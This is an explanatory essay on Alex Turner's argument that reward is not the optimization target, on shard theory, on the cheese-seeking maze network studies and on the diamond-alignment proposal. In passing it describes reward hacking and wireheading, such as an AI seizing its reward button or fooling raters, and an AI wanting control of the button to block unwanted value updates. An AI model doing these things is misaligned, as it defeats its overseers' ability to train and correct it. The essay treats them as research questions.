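# How "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" Supports Shard Theory's Account of Learned Values

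## What does "Reward is not the optimization target" claim?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, usually called the agent, observes its situation and acts. The training process then assigns a number, the reward, to what the agent did and uses it to adjust the agent. Engineers have used this method to train programs to play Go and chatbots to give answers that human raters prefer. The agent's policy is the part that turns observations into actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters.

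*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by Alex Turner, argues that reward changes how an agent makes decisions but does not thereby become the agent's goal. Textbooks commonly describe the purpose of reinforcement learning as maximizing reward, but Turner argues that it doesn't follow that a well-trained agent wants reward. If it did, a capable enough agent might neglect its task and seize control of the reward signal, a failure that AI researchers call wireheading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in 2014 that reinforcement learning inherently tends to end this way as systems become more intelligent. Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, had believed the standard view himself. He credits the insight to conversations with Quintin Pope, with whom he later published shard theory, an account of the values that such training produces instead.

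### How a reward changes a network

Turner's argument concerns policy gradient methods, which change the policy so that rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. In the simplest such method, the training process applies this update after each action:

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a|s)

Here s is the situation the agent observed, a is the action it took, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to that action in that situation. θ is all the network's parameters. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make action a more likely in situation s. R is the reward, and α is the step size, a small positive number the engineer picks in advance. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old θ.

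Suppose a robot has one parameter, θ, and picks up a piece of trash with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, that probability is 50%. When the robot picks up the trash, the gradient term is one minus that probability, or 0.5. With α = 1, a reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of picking up trash next time to about 62%. A reward of 2 would raise the probability to about 73%, a reward of 0 would leave it at 50%, and a reward of −1 would lower it to about 38%.

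Doubling the reward R has the same effect in this update as doubling the step size α. Reward scales the change to the network, and that role gives no more reason to think the network wants reward than to think it wants a particular step size. The policy π takes only the situation as input, and it runs without R once training stops.

Algorithms used in practice are more elaborate. In REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, R is the sum of all rewards from that action to the end of the episode. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from R, often an estimate of the total reward expected from that situation. If the baseline is 7, a total of 5 makes the action less likely. PPO, a popular descendant of REINFORCE, also limits how much one round of updates can change the policy. In all of these algorithms, reward still acts by setting the size and sign of parameter changes.

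Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which decisions or parameters change after a reward. The gradient in the formula assigns this credit crudely. If the robot spins round twice on its way to the bin and then receives a reward, the update makes spinning more likely too. This effect averages out only over many episodes, in which spinning brings no extra reward.

Averaged over many episodes, the formula's updates push the policy towards higher expected reward. This is what researchers usually mean when they say that reinforcement learning maximizes reward, and in this sense reward is a target of the training algorithm. Whether the trained policy itself pursues reward is a separate question that the formula doesn't settle, since nothing in it prevents a network from forming a concept of reward and acting on it. Much of the quarrel over Turner's title comes from confusing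 these two claims. In a retrospective on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner described challenging the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio over a talk at an alignment workshop, and finding him incredulous. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant only the training algorithm, but Turner was fairly sure he had meant that trained policies would maximize reward even outside the situations they had trained on.

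### A prediction, and a claim about what reward is

"Reward is not the optimization target" makes two claims. One is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not "intrinsically and primarily value" the reward signal, meaning that reward will not be the main thing they care about for its own sake. The prediction allows for an agent that knows what reward is and seeks it as a means to something else. Turner even expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values concerning reward.

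The other claim is that reward is better understood as part of a reinforcement schedule than as a utility function, which in decision theory ranks outcomes by how good they are. According to *Reward is not the optimization target*, practitioners mostly read a reward for putting away all the trash as a measure of how good that outcome is. Turner thinks of the reward as building trash-recognizing and trash-seeking routines into the network. He points to reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. An engineer who gives the robot a point for approaching the bin does not think that standing near bins is good. The forum version of the essay concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all", which is hard to reconcile with what the training algorithm does on average. Turner later made the weaker claim that reward does not automatically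 describe the trained AI's values, which is as much as his argument supports.

The claim about what reward is could be true even if the prediction is wrong. If a training run did produce an agent obsessed with reward, the rewards would still have produced that obsession by changing the agent's parameters, one update at a time.

To make the prediction testable, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get more. A high score in training is no evidence that an agent is a reward optimizer, because reward and the finished task normally come together there. Testing for one requires a situation where the agent must choose between them.

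### Pizza and trash

In Turner's first example, you get pizza with friends after work, take a bite, and the taste triggers reward in your brain. Credit assignment then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite: that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop is nearby, and that you should bite a slice when it is close to your mouth. These thoughts and decisions become more likely in similar situations. None of them is about reward, so the evening does not make you care more about reward.

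If you had gone to the shop because you thought pizza would activate your reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought instead. Enough such evenings could turn you into a person who eats, and eventually does everything, for the sake of reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* adds that you were also thinking about where the door was, so that thought would have received some of the credit too. On this account, what an agent comes to value depends on what was already driving its decisions when the reward came.

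Turner admits that people are a difficult case for his claim. He thinks most people who were not very hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is similar to reward, that is the choice a reward optimizer would make. Turner did not know how closely the two correspond in the brain, but he counts the human attachment to pleasure as the best remaining evidence that trained agents can value their own reward.

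In the second example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. Turner calls the signal a "cognition-updater" instead of "reward" because the word "reward" has pleasant associations. While the AI works, its network is presumably processing the trash, the can and the room, and the updates strengthen the routines that get trash into the can. Later the AI learns that the button triggers updates, and it considers pressing the button itself. Pressing it would make the AI more inclined to press it again. But its training has inclined it only to deal with trash, not to seek updates, so the plan has no appeal. It may even have a reason to refuse, since an AI that trained itself to press the button would stop clearing trash.

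This does not make the button safe. Pope remarked that the AI would probably want control of it anyway, to prevent updates to its values that it would not endorse. The outcome also depends on timing. If the AI happens to press the button early in training, while it is still trying things at random, credit assignment will make it more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. That is sensible, but it implies that an ordinary training accident could produce the agent he predicts will not appear.

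One objection is that an early-stage agent might think "putting this away will bring reward" and have that thought reinforced. Turner replied that if the room happened to be blue, the agent might as well think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue", and nobody expects training to produce an obsession with blue walls. This reply works for a network that starts with no concepts, but it is weaker for a language model that has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner did not analyse that setting in the 2022 essay but returned to it in 2025.

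### Why convergence theorems do not settle the matter

Mathematicians have proved that certain reinforcement learning algorithms arrive at an optimal policy, one that collects as much reward as possible. A reader might take such a proof to mean that enough training must produce a reward maximizer. Turner's answer begins with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible state of the world. It repeatedly updates each entry by looking at the neighbouring states:

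V(s) ← max over a of [r(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose entering some distant state gives a reward of 100 and γ is 0.9. The first sweep through the table gives the state one step away a value of 100. The second gives the state two steps away a value of 90, and the third gives the state three steps away a value of 81. Eventually the reward raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach it.

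*Reward is not the optimization target* supposes that in the distant state, you take an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough sweeps, the value reaches your current state, and the optimal policy is to set off. If the theorem described human learning, your learning algorithm could force you to become an addict. Your learning algorithm doesn't do this, because you have never tried the drug and can decline to try it.

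Value iteration needs no exploration because it starts with a full description of the world. Algorithms that learn from experience have to explore. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only if it explores without limit, but a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Policy gradients have a weaker guarantee. Under the usual conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve but which may be far from the best policy.

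The update rule explains why rare actions matter so little. When a policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities in the standard way, the average update to an action's score equals the action's probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. Consider an agent that does its task half the time for a reward of 2, presses a button one time in a million for a reward of 100, and otherwise idles for no reward. The average reward is about 1, so the average update is about 0.5 × 1 for the task and 0.000001 × 99 for the button. The button's update is about five thousand times smaller, although its reward is fifty times larger.

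That average obscures the one occasion when the agent does press. The update on that occasion is large, and as critics of Turner have pointed out, a policy that tampers with its own reward is nearly always close to optimal. An agent that stumbled on tampering once would be pushed strongly towards it. So the argument about exploration shows that agents need not become reward optimizers, but it doesn't show that they won't.

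### Two corrections and the case of planning systems

Turner has narrowed the essay's claims twice. The original version stated that, in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that preceded it. In November 2022 he withdrew this with the note "This is not true in general", and rewrote the passage in *Reward is not the optimization target* to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The policy gradient formula moves parameters in whatever direction makes the action more probable, which may create a new computation instead of strengthening one that was running. This matters because the pizza and trash examples depend on which computations were running. Turner still thinks that networks learn more easily when they can build on concepts they already have. For example, an animal that already flees wolves can readily learn, from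 one frightening bear, to flee large furry animals. This tendency is plausible, but it doesn't prove that an agent that never thought about reward cannot come to value it.

The second change, in September 2023, was a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free method adjusts behaviour directly from experience, whereas a model-based one predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. The note followed an exchange with the writer Gwern, who had described a program that searches through possible futures for the one with the highest reward. Gwern asked in what sense such a program does not optimize reward, and Turner agreed that it does optimize reward. His essay had already made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose whatever maximizes expected reward.

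Turner and Gwern then disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Turner denies that the system as a whole optimizes reward. The search scores most positions with a value function the network has learned, and uses the actual result only when it reaches the end of a game. He adds that the program played extremely well even without the search. Gwern regards the network as a stored approximation of the search. With enough time, he argues, the search would follow every line of play to the end of the game, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. He also cites the way such programs give up pieces or territory when ahead to make the win more certain, because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

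The appeal to unlimited search has the same weakness as the convergence theorems, since no program searches that far. The sacrifices are better evidence because they show that capturing pieces is not the program's goal. But they cannot show that it pursues reward rather than victory, because the two always coincide in Go. Turner lists winning among the things other than reward that such a system might be optimizing.

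Gwern's other objection is that a model-free algorithm can train a network that then learns and plans on its own. He describes a choice between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull left, and if the experimenter swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left until many further updates have undone the habit. The same algorithm can also train a network that has memory and sees its past rewards. After training through many swaps, this network responds to a new one by pulling the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switching, so its behaviour follows the reward without any update to its parameters. By Turner's definition this is still not clearly a reward optimizer, because pulling levers for reward is the entire task, so doing the task can't be separated from pursuing reward. But it does refute any argument that a trained policy doesn't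 track reward simply because its training method is model-free.

Turner replies that although his essay analysed only the model-free case, its claim about what reward is applies to any algorithm that uses reward to compute local changes to the agent. He allows that the choice of algorithm might matter for the essay's prediction about what agents value, and he judges this by where a system's competence comes from. A system optimizes reward if most of its competence comes from explicit search for high reward. If most of it comes from learned judgements about which situations are worth reaching, what the system pursues depends on which situations it has learned to favour.

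## How does shard theory get from reward to values?

If reward doesn't automatically become an agent's goal, something else has to explain what the agent comes to want. Pope and Turner offered an explanation for people in *The shard theory of human values*, published in September 2022. The essay comes directly after *Reward is not the optimization target* in *Shard Theory*, a sequence of twelve essays (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022). Pope and Turner argue that people learn their values over a lifetime, and that a fairly crude innate reward system is enough to start the process. They reject the view that human values are a complicated set of drives that evolution wrote into the genome.

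### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner first assume that people learn most of the circuits in the cortex from scratch. The cortex is the outer part of the brain and does much of our perceiving and planning. Genes lay out its large-scale wiring, but its local connections start out more or less random, like the parameters of an untrained network. Pope told the podcast AXRP in June 2023 that genes specify the structure of the cortex at birth, but that this specification contains little information about behaviour. A concept such as death therefore won't form at a predictable set of neurons, so genes can't simply wire a fear response to it.

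Shard theory next assumes that the brain does self-supervised learning, constantly predicting what it will sense next and learning from its errors. This gives a person a world model, a stock of concepts and predictions about their surroundings. Finally, it assumes that the brain does reinforcement learning. Innate circuits trigger reward after simple events such as tasting sugar, and credit assignment then works as it did in the pizza example.

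Pope sees the same combination in language models, which learn mostly by predicting text and then receive a little reinforcement learning. He told AXRP that this resemblance was evidence for his picture of the brain. He acknowledged that the timing differs, since people receive rewards from birth, whereas developers usually add reinforcement learning after most of the prediction is done.

### From a reflex to a plan

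The essay's main example is a baby with an innate circuit that rewards the taste of sugar. The baby flails at a juice pouch, some juice reaches its mouth, and the circuit triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens whatever led to that movement, which at this age may be little more than a link between seeing juice and stretching out an arm. This reflex is the beginning of a shard, Pope and Turner's term for a set of influences on decisions that are activated by context and were formed by similar past reinforcement events.

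Meanwhile, the baby's world model improves. Once the baby knows that things still exist when it can't see them, it can turn around for juice that is behind it. If it gets the juice, reward strengthens turning around as well. Later, the child can predict that walking to the kitchen will lead to juice. The shard that began as a response to seeing juice now also responds to the prediction that a plan will lead to juice.

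By this time, several shards may influence the same decision. A child who likes both juice and company may have to choose between going to the kitchen and staying with a friend. Pope and Turner call the process that settles this "bidding". The juice shard makes the child more likely to choose plans that the child's world model connects with juice, and perhaps less likely to choose plans without it. Pope and Turner offer bidding as a useful way to think about the process and don't specify how the brain combines the bids.

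The shard forms around juice because the baby was responding to juice, not to its reward circuit, when the reward came. If that person later learns that an electrode could stimulate the circuit directly, they are in the same position as the trash-collecting AI with its button. The juice shard doesn't favour using the electrode, and it bids against doing so if the world model predicts that the person would then seek stimulation instead of juice. A reflex couldn't do this, because it requires responding to predicted changes in the person's future choices.

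The same account is meant to explain more complex values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley institute where Turner was then a researcher, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens thoughts such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke. With enough repetition, this produces an influence on decisions that one might call valuing friendship.

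### A worked illustration

The following toy example is not from the essay, but it shows how a reward can produce an influence that depends on context. Suppose a policy reaches for juice with this probability:

P(reach) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x))

Here x lists features of the situation, with 1 for each active feature and 0 for each inactive one. The policy has a learned weight for each feature, and w·x is the sum of the weights of the active features. All weights start at 0, so at first the policy reaches half the time in every situation.

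The features "juice visible" and "hungry" are active, the policy reaches for the juice, and a reward R follows. The policy-gradient update adds αR(1 − P) to the weight of each active feature, where α is the learning rate and P is the probability the policy assigned to reaching. With αR = 1 and P = 0.5, each weight increases by 0.5.

| Situation after one update | w·x | Probability of reaching |
|---|---|---|
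| Juice visible and hungry | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| Juice visible, not hungry | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

The update also credits anything else that happened to be active, as with the robot that spun on its way to the bin. If a blue cup was on the table, "blue cup visible" also gains 0.5, and the policy will reach 62% of the time when only the cup is visible. Unrewarded reaches for the cup correct this only if the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

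The cup's weight also depends on when the cup first appears. If the policy already reaches for juice 95% of the time by then, the same reward adds only 0.05 to that weight, a tenth as much, because earlier learning already accounts for most of the behavior.

The weights can serve as literal bids, since each active feature pushes the total up or down. But the example starts with predefined features and has no world model. It shows how a reflex can come to depend on context but omits the harder step from reflexes to plans.

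### What the reward thesis leaves open

Turner's claim about reward explains why an agent won't automatically want the electrode. It doesn't imply that an agent will have many values, that those values will be active only in certain situations, or that they will bid for plans. An agent that wants only to collect trash, in every situation, is as consistent with the claim as a person with many shards.

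Shard theory needs three further assumptions to explain how shards form. Rewards must arrive in varied situations, each reward must mainly affect decisions in similar situations, and later learning must not merge the resulting shards into a single goal. Childhood plausibly meets the first two conditions. AI training less clearly meets them if every reward follows the same task in the same setting. Whether the third holds depends partly on what agents do when they reflect on their own values, and the diamond proposal depends on this too.

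Readers often treat "reward is not the optimization target" as a premise of shard theory, but the shard essay lists it among the insights that came from the theory, so each idea supports the other. Both came out of Pope and Turner's joint thinking, so the agreement between the two ideas is not independent evidence for either.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that shards add predictive power. He compared the theory to the setup of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A system could learn its picture of the world mostly by prediction and have one value network trained on sparse, hard-coded rewards. Shard theory seems to replace this value network with a collection of shards, and Roger could not see how that would change the predictions. This is a fair challenge to the 2022 essay. To answer it, shard theory's proponents would have to specify in advance which situations activate which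 influences.

It isn't settled what corresponds to reward in people. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described two demands on reward that are in tension. Reward should be simple enough to be an innate learning signal, but it should also be what has basic value for the agent, the thing it is trying to achieve. Shard theory keeps the first demand and drops the second. This neatly resolves the tension, but the theory then needs another explanation of why people care so much about pleasure.

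### Children, pigeons and genes

Shard theory makes some predictions about people, including one about Peter Singer's thought experiment of the drowning child. Most people would ruin their clothes to save a child from a pond in front of them, but far fewer would give what the clothes cost to save a child far away. Pope and Turner argue that people's early rewards for helping came mostly when the person in need was nearby, so the resulting shards activate more strongly when the sufferer is in view. The difference is weak support for the theory, because people already knew about it and an evolutionary account based on life in small groups predicts it too. A better test would be whether distance matters less to people who learned to help mainly through letters or screens.

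A pigeon experiment that David and Harriet Williams reported in 1969 doesn't fit the simple story about juice well. The pigeons saw a key light up shortly before food arrived, but any peck at the lit key cancelled the food. Most of them kept pecking anyway. If reward simply strengthened the behaviour that came before it, the pecking should have died out. The usual explanation is that pigeons have an innate tendency to peck at whatever signals food. If so, a learned prediction triggered a hard-wired behaviour, which the juice story doesn't account for.

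The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a broader objection in October 2022. He called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account and argued that behaviour genetics contradicts it. His main evidence was heritability, the share of a population's variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. A large review of twin studies put the average for human traits at 49%, and Miller cited a figure of about 40% for political values. He added that heritability often rises with age, whereas he took shard theory to imply that genes matter less as experience accumulates. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

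This reading surprised Pope and Turner. They replied that shard theory is about how genes can influence values, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. The rough guess from their side was that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait. Miller had also pointed out that genes build hearts and spines without scanning a finished one. The reply was that hard-coded circuits have particular difficulty locating a concept in a world model the brain has not yet learned.

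Steven Byrnes, a researcher who had earlier written about learning from scratch in the brain, gave a more specific answer. In his account, people differ in their innate reward functions and take time to find the ways of living that suit them. A sheltered child's reward function might make authoritarian ideas appealing, but this would not show until the child encountered such ideas. The heritability of political views would then rise with age even though they are learned. Byrnes also thinks innate rewards change as the body develops, for example at puberty.

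These replies answer the objection from heritability, but they make the theory compatible with almost any level of heritability, so the heritability data don't support it. Byrnes also gives innate rewards a larger role than the essay did. He would not have called the reward circuitry "crude", and he guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, though describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Much of the disagreement with Miller is about the word "values", which Pope and Turner use for something closer to what Byrnes calls desires. Genes may well affect how much someone enjoys scenery, even though no gene is specifically for liking a particular river.

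Psychologists have long known that learning depends on context. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared shard theory with research on learning and found that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning. ErisApprentice also objected that the theory ignores top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning less local than the theory suggests.

Other readers thought little in it was new. One reviewer on the forum LessWrong judged most of the essay's claims true or nearly true, but almost none of the true ones original. The reviewer traced them to earlier work on predictive processing and on models of the mind as many agents, and complained that the new vocabulary made this work harder to find. Another reader saw a close parallel in an account of how lampreys decide what to do, in which regions of the fish's brain each send a "bid" for one behaviour, such as fleeing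 or mating, and a structure called the striatum selects the strongest. The reader took this as independent support for shard theory, although it is also evidence that the idea of bidding is not new.

Turner was frustrated at being told that everyone already knew this, often by people he thought had not understood the theory. To him, the usual view of networks as bundles of heuristics suggests many shallow statistical rules. Shard theory is about how heuristics interlock and gradually build up intelligence and agency. The difference in emphasis is real, but the 2022 essay describes this build-up mainly through the story of the baby.

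### The network that looked for cheese

Turner later explained that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Further theory also seemed less important to him because he had not "empirically confirmed" some of his basic suspicions that real systems develop several situational shards. He decided to look for evidence, which led to a study of a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes.

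*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023), a project that Turner supervised, examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with PPO, giving a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five area of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. AI researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

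Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting that it would reach the cheese would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. This moderate improvement shows that the mouse's choice depended partly on the layout.

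The most interesting result is that cheese attracted the mouse more when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to reach it. An agent with two fixed goals and a preference for quick rewards would care about the number of steps instead. The network receives the whole maze as input, so it didn't need to rely on straight-line distance. This looks more like an influence activated by nearby cheese than a calculation of the shortest route.

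The researchers also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked the mouse's preferred move at the point where the paths split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse towards a spot the researchers chose. This did not work for every spot, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking machinery that they had not found.

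In a further experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the change in activity that cheese normally causes, and the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. A similar edit strengthened its tendency to go to the corner. Applying both edits together produced both effects, which suggests that the tendencies are at least partly separate inside the network. The edits did not work in reverse, however. Adding the cheese pattern did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, although one might expect it to if the pattern measured how much the network valued cheese.

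This is good evidence that a trained network can have more than one goal-like tendency and that the situation affects which one controls its behavior. It is weaker evidence for shard theory in general. The researchers chose this network because it misgeneralized, and reaching the cheese had always meant going to the corner in training, so the setup was almost bound to produce two tendencies. The study also provides little evidence about whether agents want reward. The mouse often passed up the rewarded cheese, but a small maze-solving network presumably has no concept of reward to pursue.

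Later experiments on the same network removed the maze's walls and found that the cheese affected the mouse's movements when it was nearby but made almost no difference when it was far away, even though the network still registered it. The maze has also become a standard test, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt it as "Cheese in the Corner" for research on preventing this kind of failure.

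In May 2026, Brown and Young published *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, a broader test of how training history shapes goals. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one target, and the other 96 learned one target and then another. The researchers then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first.

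Several of their results match the toy example with the juice and the cup. The agents generalized from particular features of their targets, and shape usually mattered more than colour, although both had predicted reward equally well. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. As a result, swapping the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences. Brown and Young could predict much of this by simulating a few adjustable quantities under policy-gradient updates, an approach partly inspired by psychologists' models of conditioning.

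Another of Brown and Young's findings fits shard theory less well. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs held back for testing. One stable ranking therefore described most of an agent's choices, without values that switch on and off. But they measured each preference over 100 different mazes, which would average out any effect of distance like the one seen in the cheese maze.

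## How would the diamond proposal work, and where might it fail?

Researchers often divide AI alignment into choosing a good training objective (outer alignment) and getting the AI to pursue that objective (inner alignment). Turner objected to this division, and a reader remarked that his criticism was more specific than his alternative. Turner responded in October 2022 with *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a hypothetical story in which developers use only ordinary rewards and well-chosen training examples to train an AI to make a lot of diamonds.

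Turner invented most of the details and expected many of them to be wrong. He also thought that highly capable AI was more likely to come from language models than from the robot in his story. But he claimed that some version of the plan would work, given good design choices, and that its open problems were easier than those of other approaches.

### Why diamonds?

People disagree about what they value but mostly agree about what a diamond is. The story therefore tests whether developers can give an AI a value they have chosen, without first settling what kind of future they want. The AI succeeds if it makes a lot of diamonds, even though in the story it also kills everyone. Turner expected the same approach to be harder with human values, but not impossible.

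The diamond goal comes from an older problem posed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's problem was to design an AI that would definitely maximize the amount of diamond, even in an idealized setting with unlimited computing power. Turner instead wanted an AI that makes plenty of diamonds but can also value chess or power. In December 2022 he added a note to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* saying that he was not trying to build a pure maximizer, which he considered "extremely hard and anti-natural".

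Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the proposal missed the point of the original problem, which was to teach researchers how to aim an AI at any chosen target. They would not learn this from an AI that happened to make some diamonds. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all* (2023), he complained that people often answer the diamond problem with training methods that might make an AI care about diamonds a little, in some contexts. Turner thought MIRI had chosen the wrong problem. He compared his plan to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the trained network will recognize anything.

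Soares is right that Turner's plan would not solve MIRI's problem. But this is an objection to the plan only if an AI with a mixture of values can't be relied on to keep making diamonds. Whether it can depends on the later stages of the story.

### What the reward has to do

The developers in the story reward a robot for going near diamonds. This would be a terrible choice if the trained robot pursued reward, because it could glue a diamond to its own chest or take over the computer that issues the rewards. The developers would then need a reward that no plan could exploit.

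Turner's thesis about reward removes this requirement. If reward only changes how the robot makes decisions, the reward has to be right in the situations the robot meets during training, but it doesn't have to be safe to maximize. For the early stage, Turner imagined someone watching the robot approach objects between 50 and 1,000 times, which is few enough for a jeweller to check the stones by hand.

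This saves developers a lot of work, but much remains. Turner conceded that they might need to be quite skilful at rewarding the situations that do come up. The rewards must also build an influence based on diamonds rather than on something that usually accompanies diamonds.

### From a concept to an approach

The AI first learns to predict a large body of images, text and other data, with more material about diamonds than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. These stages are meant to give the AI a concept of diamond before reinforcement learning begins, so that rewards can reinforce decisions that use it.

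Turner relies here on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. One reader thought Turner greatly overestimated how natural the concept of diamond is. Another worried that there may be too many natural concepts. If many of them are similar, training that is only roughly right will teach the AI one of them, but probably not the one the developers meant.

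To train the robot to distinguish diamonds from other objects, the developers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or a small object that isn't a diamond. It gets neither reward nor penalty when nothing is in front of it.

The toy policy from the juice example shows how this could work. Suppose it has a weight, starting at 0, for each of four features: object, shiny, gem and diamond. The robot approaches a diamond and gets a reward of 1, which raises every weight by 0.5. It then approaches a sapphire, a white shiny object and some chairs, in that order, and gets a reward of −1 each time.

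| In front of the robot | Active features | Probability of approach after the diamond | After the three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | object, shiny, gem, diamond | 88% | 56% |
| Sapphire | object, shiny, gem | 82% | 44% |
| White shiny object | object, shiny | 73% | 36% |
| Chairs | object | 62% | 37% |

After the first reward, the robot favors sapphires nearly as much as diamonds. The penalties lower the weights for object, shiny and gem but don't change the diamond weight, because that feature wasn't active. Further rounds would widen the gap between diamonds and sapphires. The example works only because the policy starts with a diamond feature, which pretraining has to provide.

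Turner suggested examining the network to find cases that only its diamond feature sorts correctly. He also mentioned researcher Charles Foster's trick of putting a label reading "diamond" under the stone to activate the concept more strongly. Since the robot reacts to its own concept, the developers never have to define a diamond by purity or molecular structure. Things that activate the concept more strongly attract the robot more, so it will head for typical diamonds.

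Soares expected the training to produce many other goals, such as valuing glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than the existence of diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of his main worries but thought simple measures would probably deal with it. He also asked why these goals would replace a value for diamonds instead of existing alongside it. That is a fair question, but a value for diamonds that exists alongside others only helps if the others don't later override it.

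### Fake diamonds

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought most of the individual steps were right but that the plan had a fatal flaw. Turner had originally written that the presence of a diamond would "perfectly classify" the cases in which the robot should approach, which assumes that the developers never make a mistake. If they do, Wentworth argued, the AI will learn whatever predicts their rewards, including the mistaken ones. The plan does offer some protection, because at this stage the AI doesn't know about the training process and so can't game it on purpose. The contrasting cases are also meant to rule out substitutes for diamonds, but they help only if the developers reward them correctly.

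To illustrate his argument, we can add a feature to the toy policy that is active whenever something looks like a diamond to the developers. A real diamond raises the weights for "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" equally. A convincing fake that the developers reward raises only the second. If no mistake ever favours "diamond", the weight for "looks like a diamond" can't fall below the weight for "diamond", and a single rewarded fake makes it larger.

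Turner first replied that the AI already has a concept of diamond at this stage but has never seen anyone hand out rewards. Pope added that learners rarely work out the hidden process behind their rewards. People don't end up pursuing the activity of their own reward circuits, and even neuroscientists had to discover that those circuits exist. Wentworth partly accepted this but said the AI only has to pick up a simple pattern in the errors, not understand the whole process. He cited a robot that learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball, which made human raters think it had grasped the ball.

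Turner then asked what would go wrong if the developers rewarded 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones. Wentworth answered that missed rewards are mostly harmless and that the danger comes from rewarding the wrong thing. Turner still wasn't worried, because he expected the AI to value both diamonds and things that look like them, and he thought later rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, would mostly strengthen the first value. This answers the claim that a few mistakes must be fatal, but it doesn't explain which value would guide the AI's behavior when the two conflict.

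In the diamond case, the developers place the objects themselves, so they can record which ones are fake and include uncut diamonds that don't look like jewellery. If the robot's sensors can tell the difference, these examples favour the true concept. Wentworth allowed that an error-free diamond dataset might be possible, though difficult. He was more worried about human values, for which nobody has an authoritative source of correct labels.

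Wentworth also pointed out that the story never rewards the AI for making diamonds. An AI rewarded for approaching diamonds might only want to be near them, and might even dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner agreed that the developers could add rewards for production, but he expected the AI to want more diamonds anyway. He noted that he would like people to build Dyson swarms, which are large groups of solar collectors around a star, although nobody had ever rewarded him for building one. Rewarding production seems much safer than counting on the AI to develop this desire without it.

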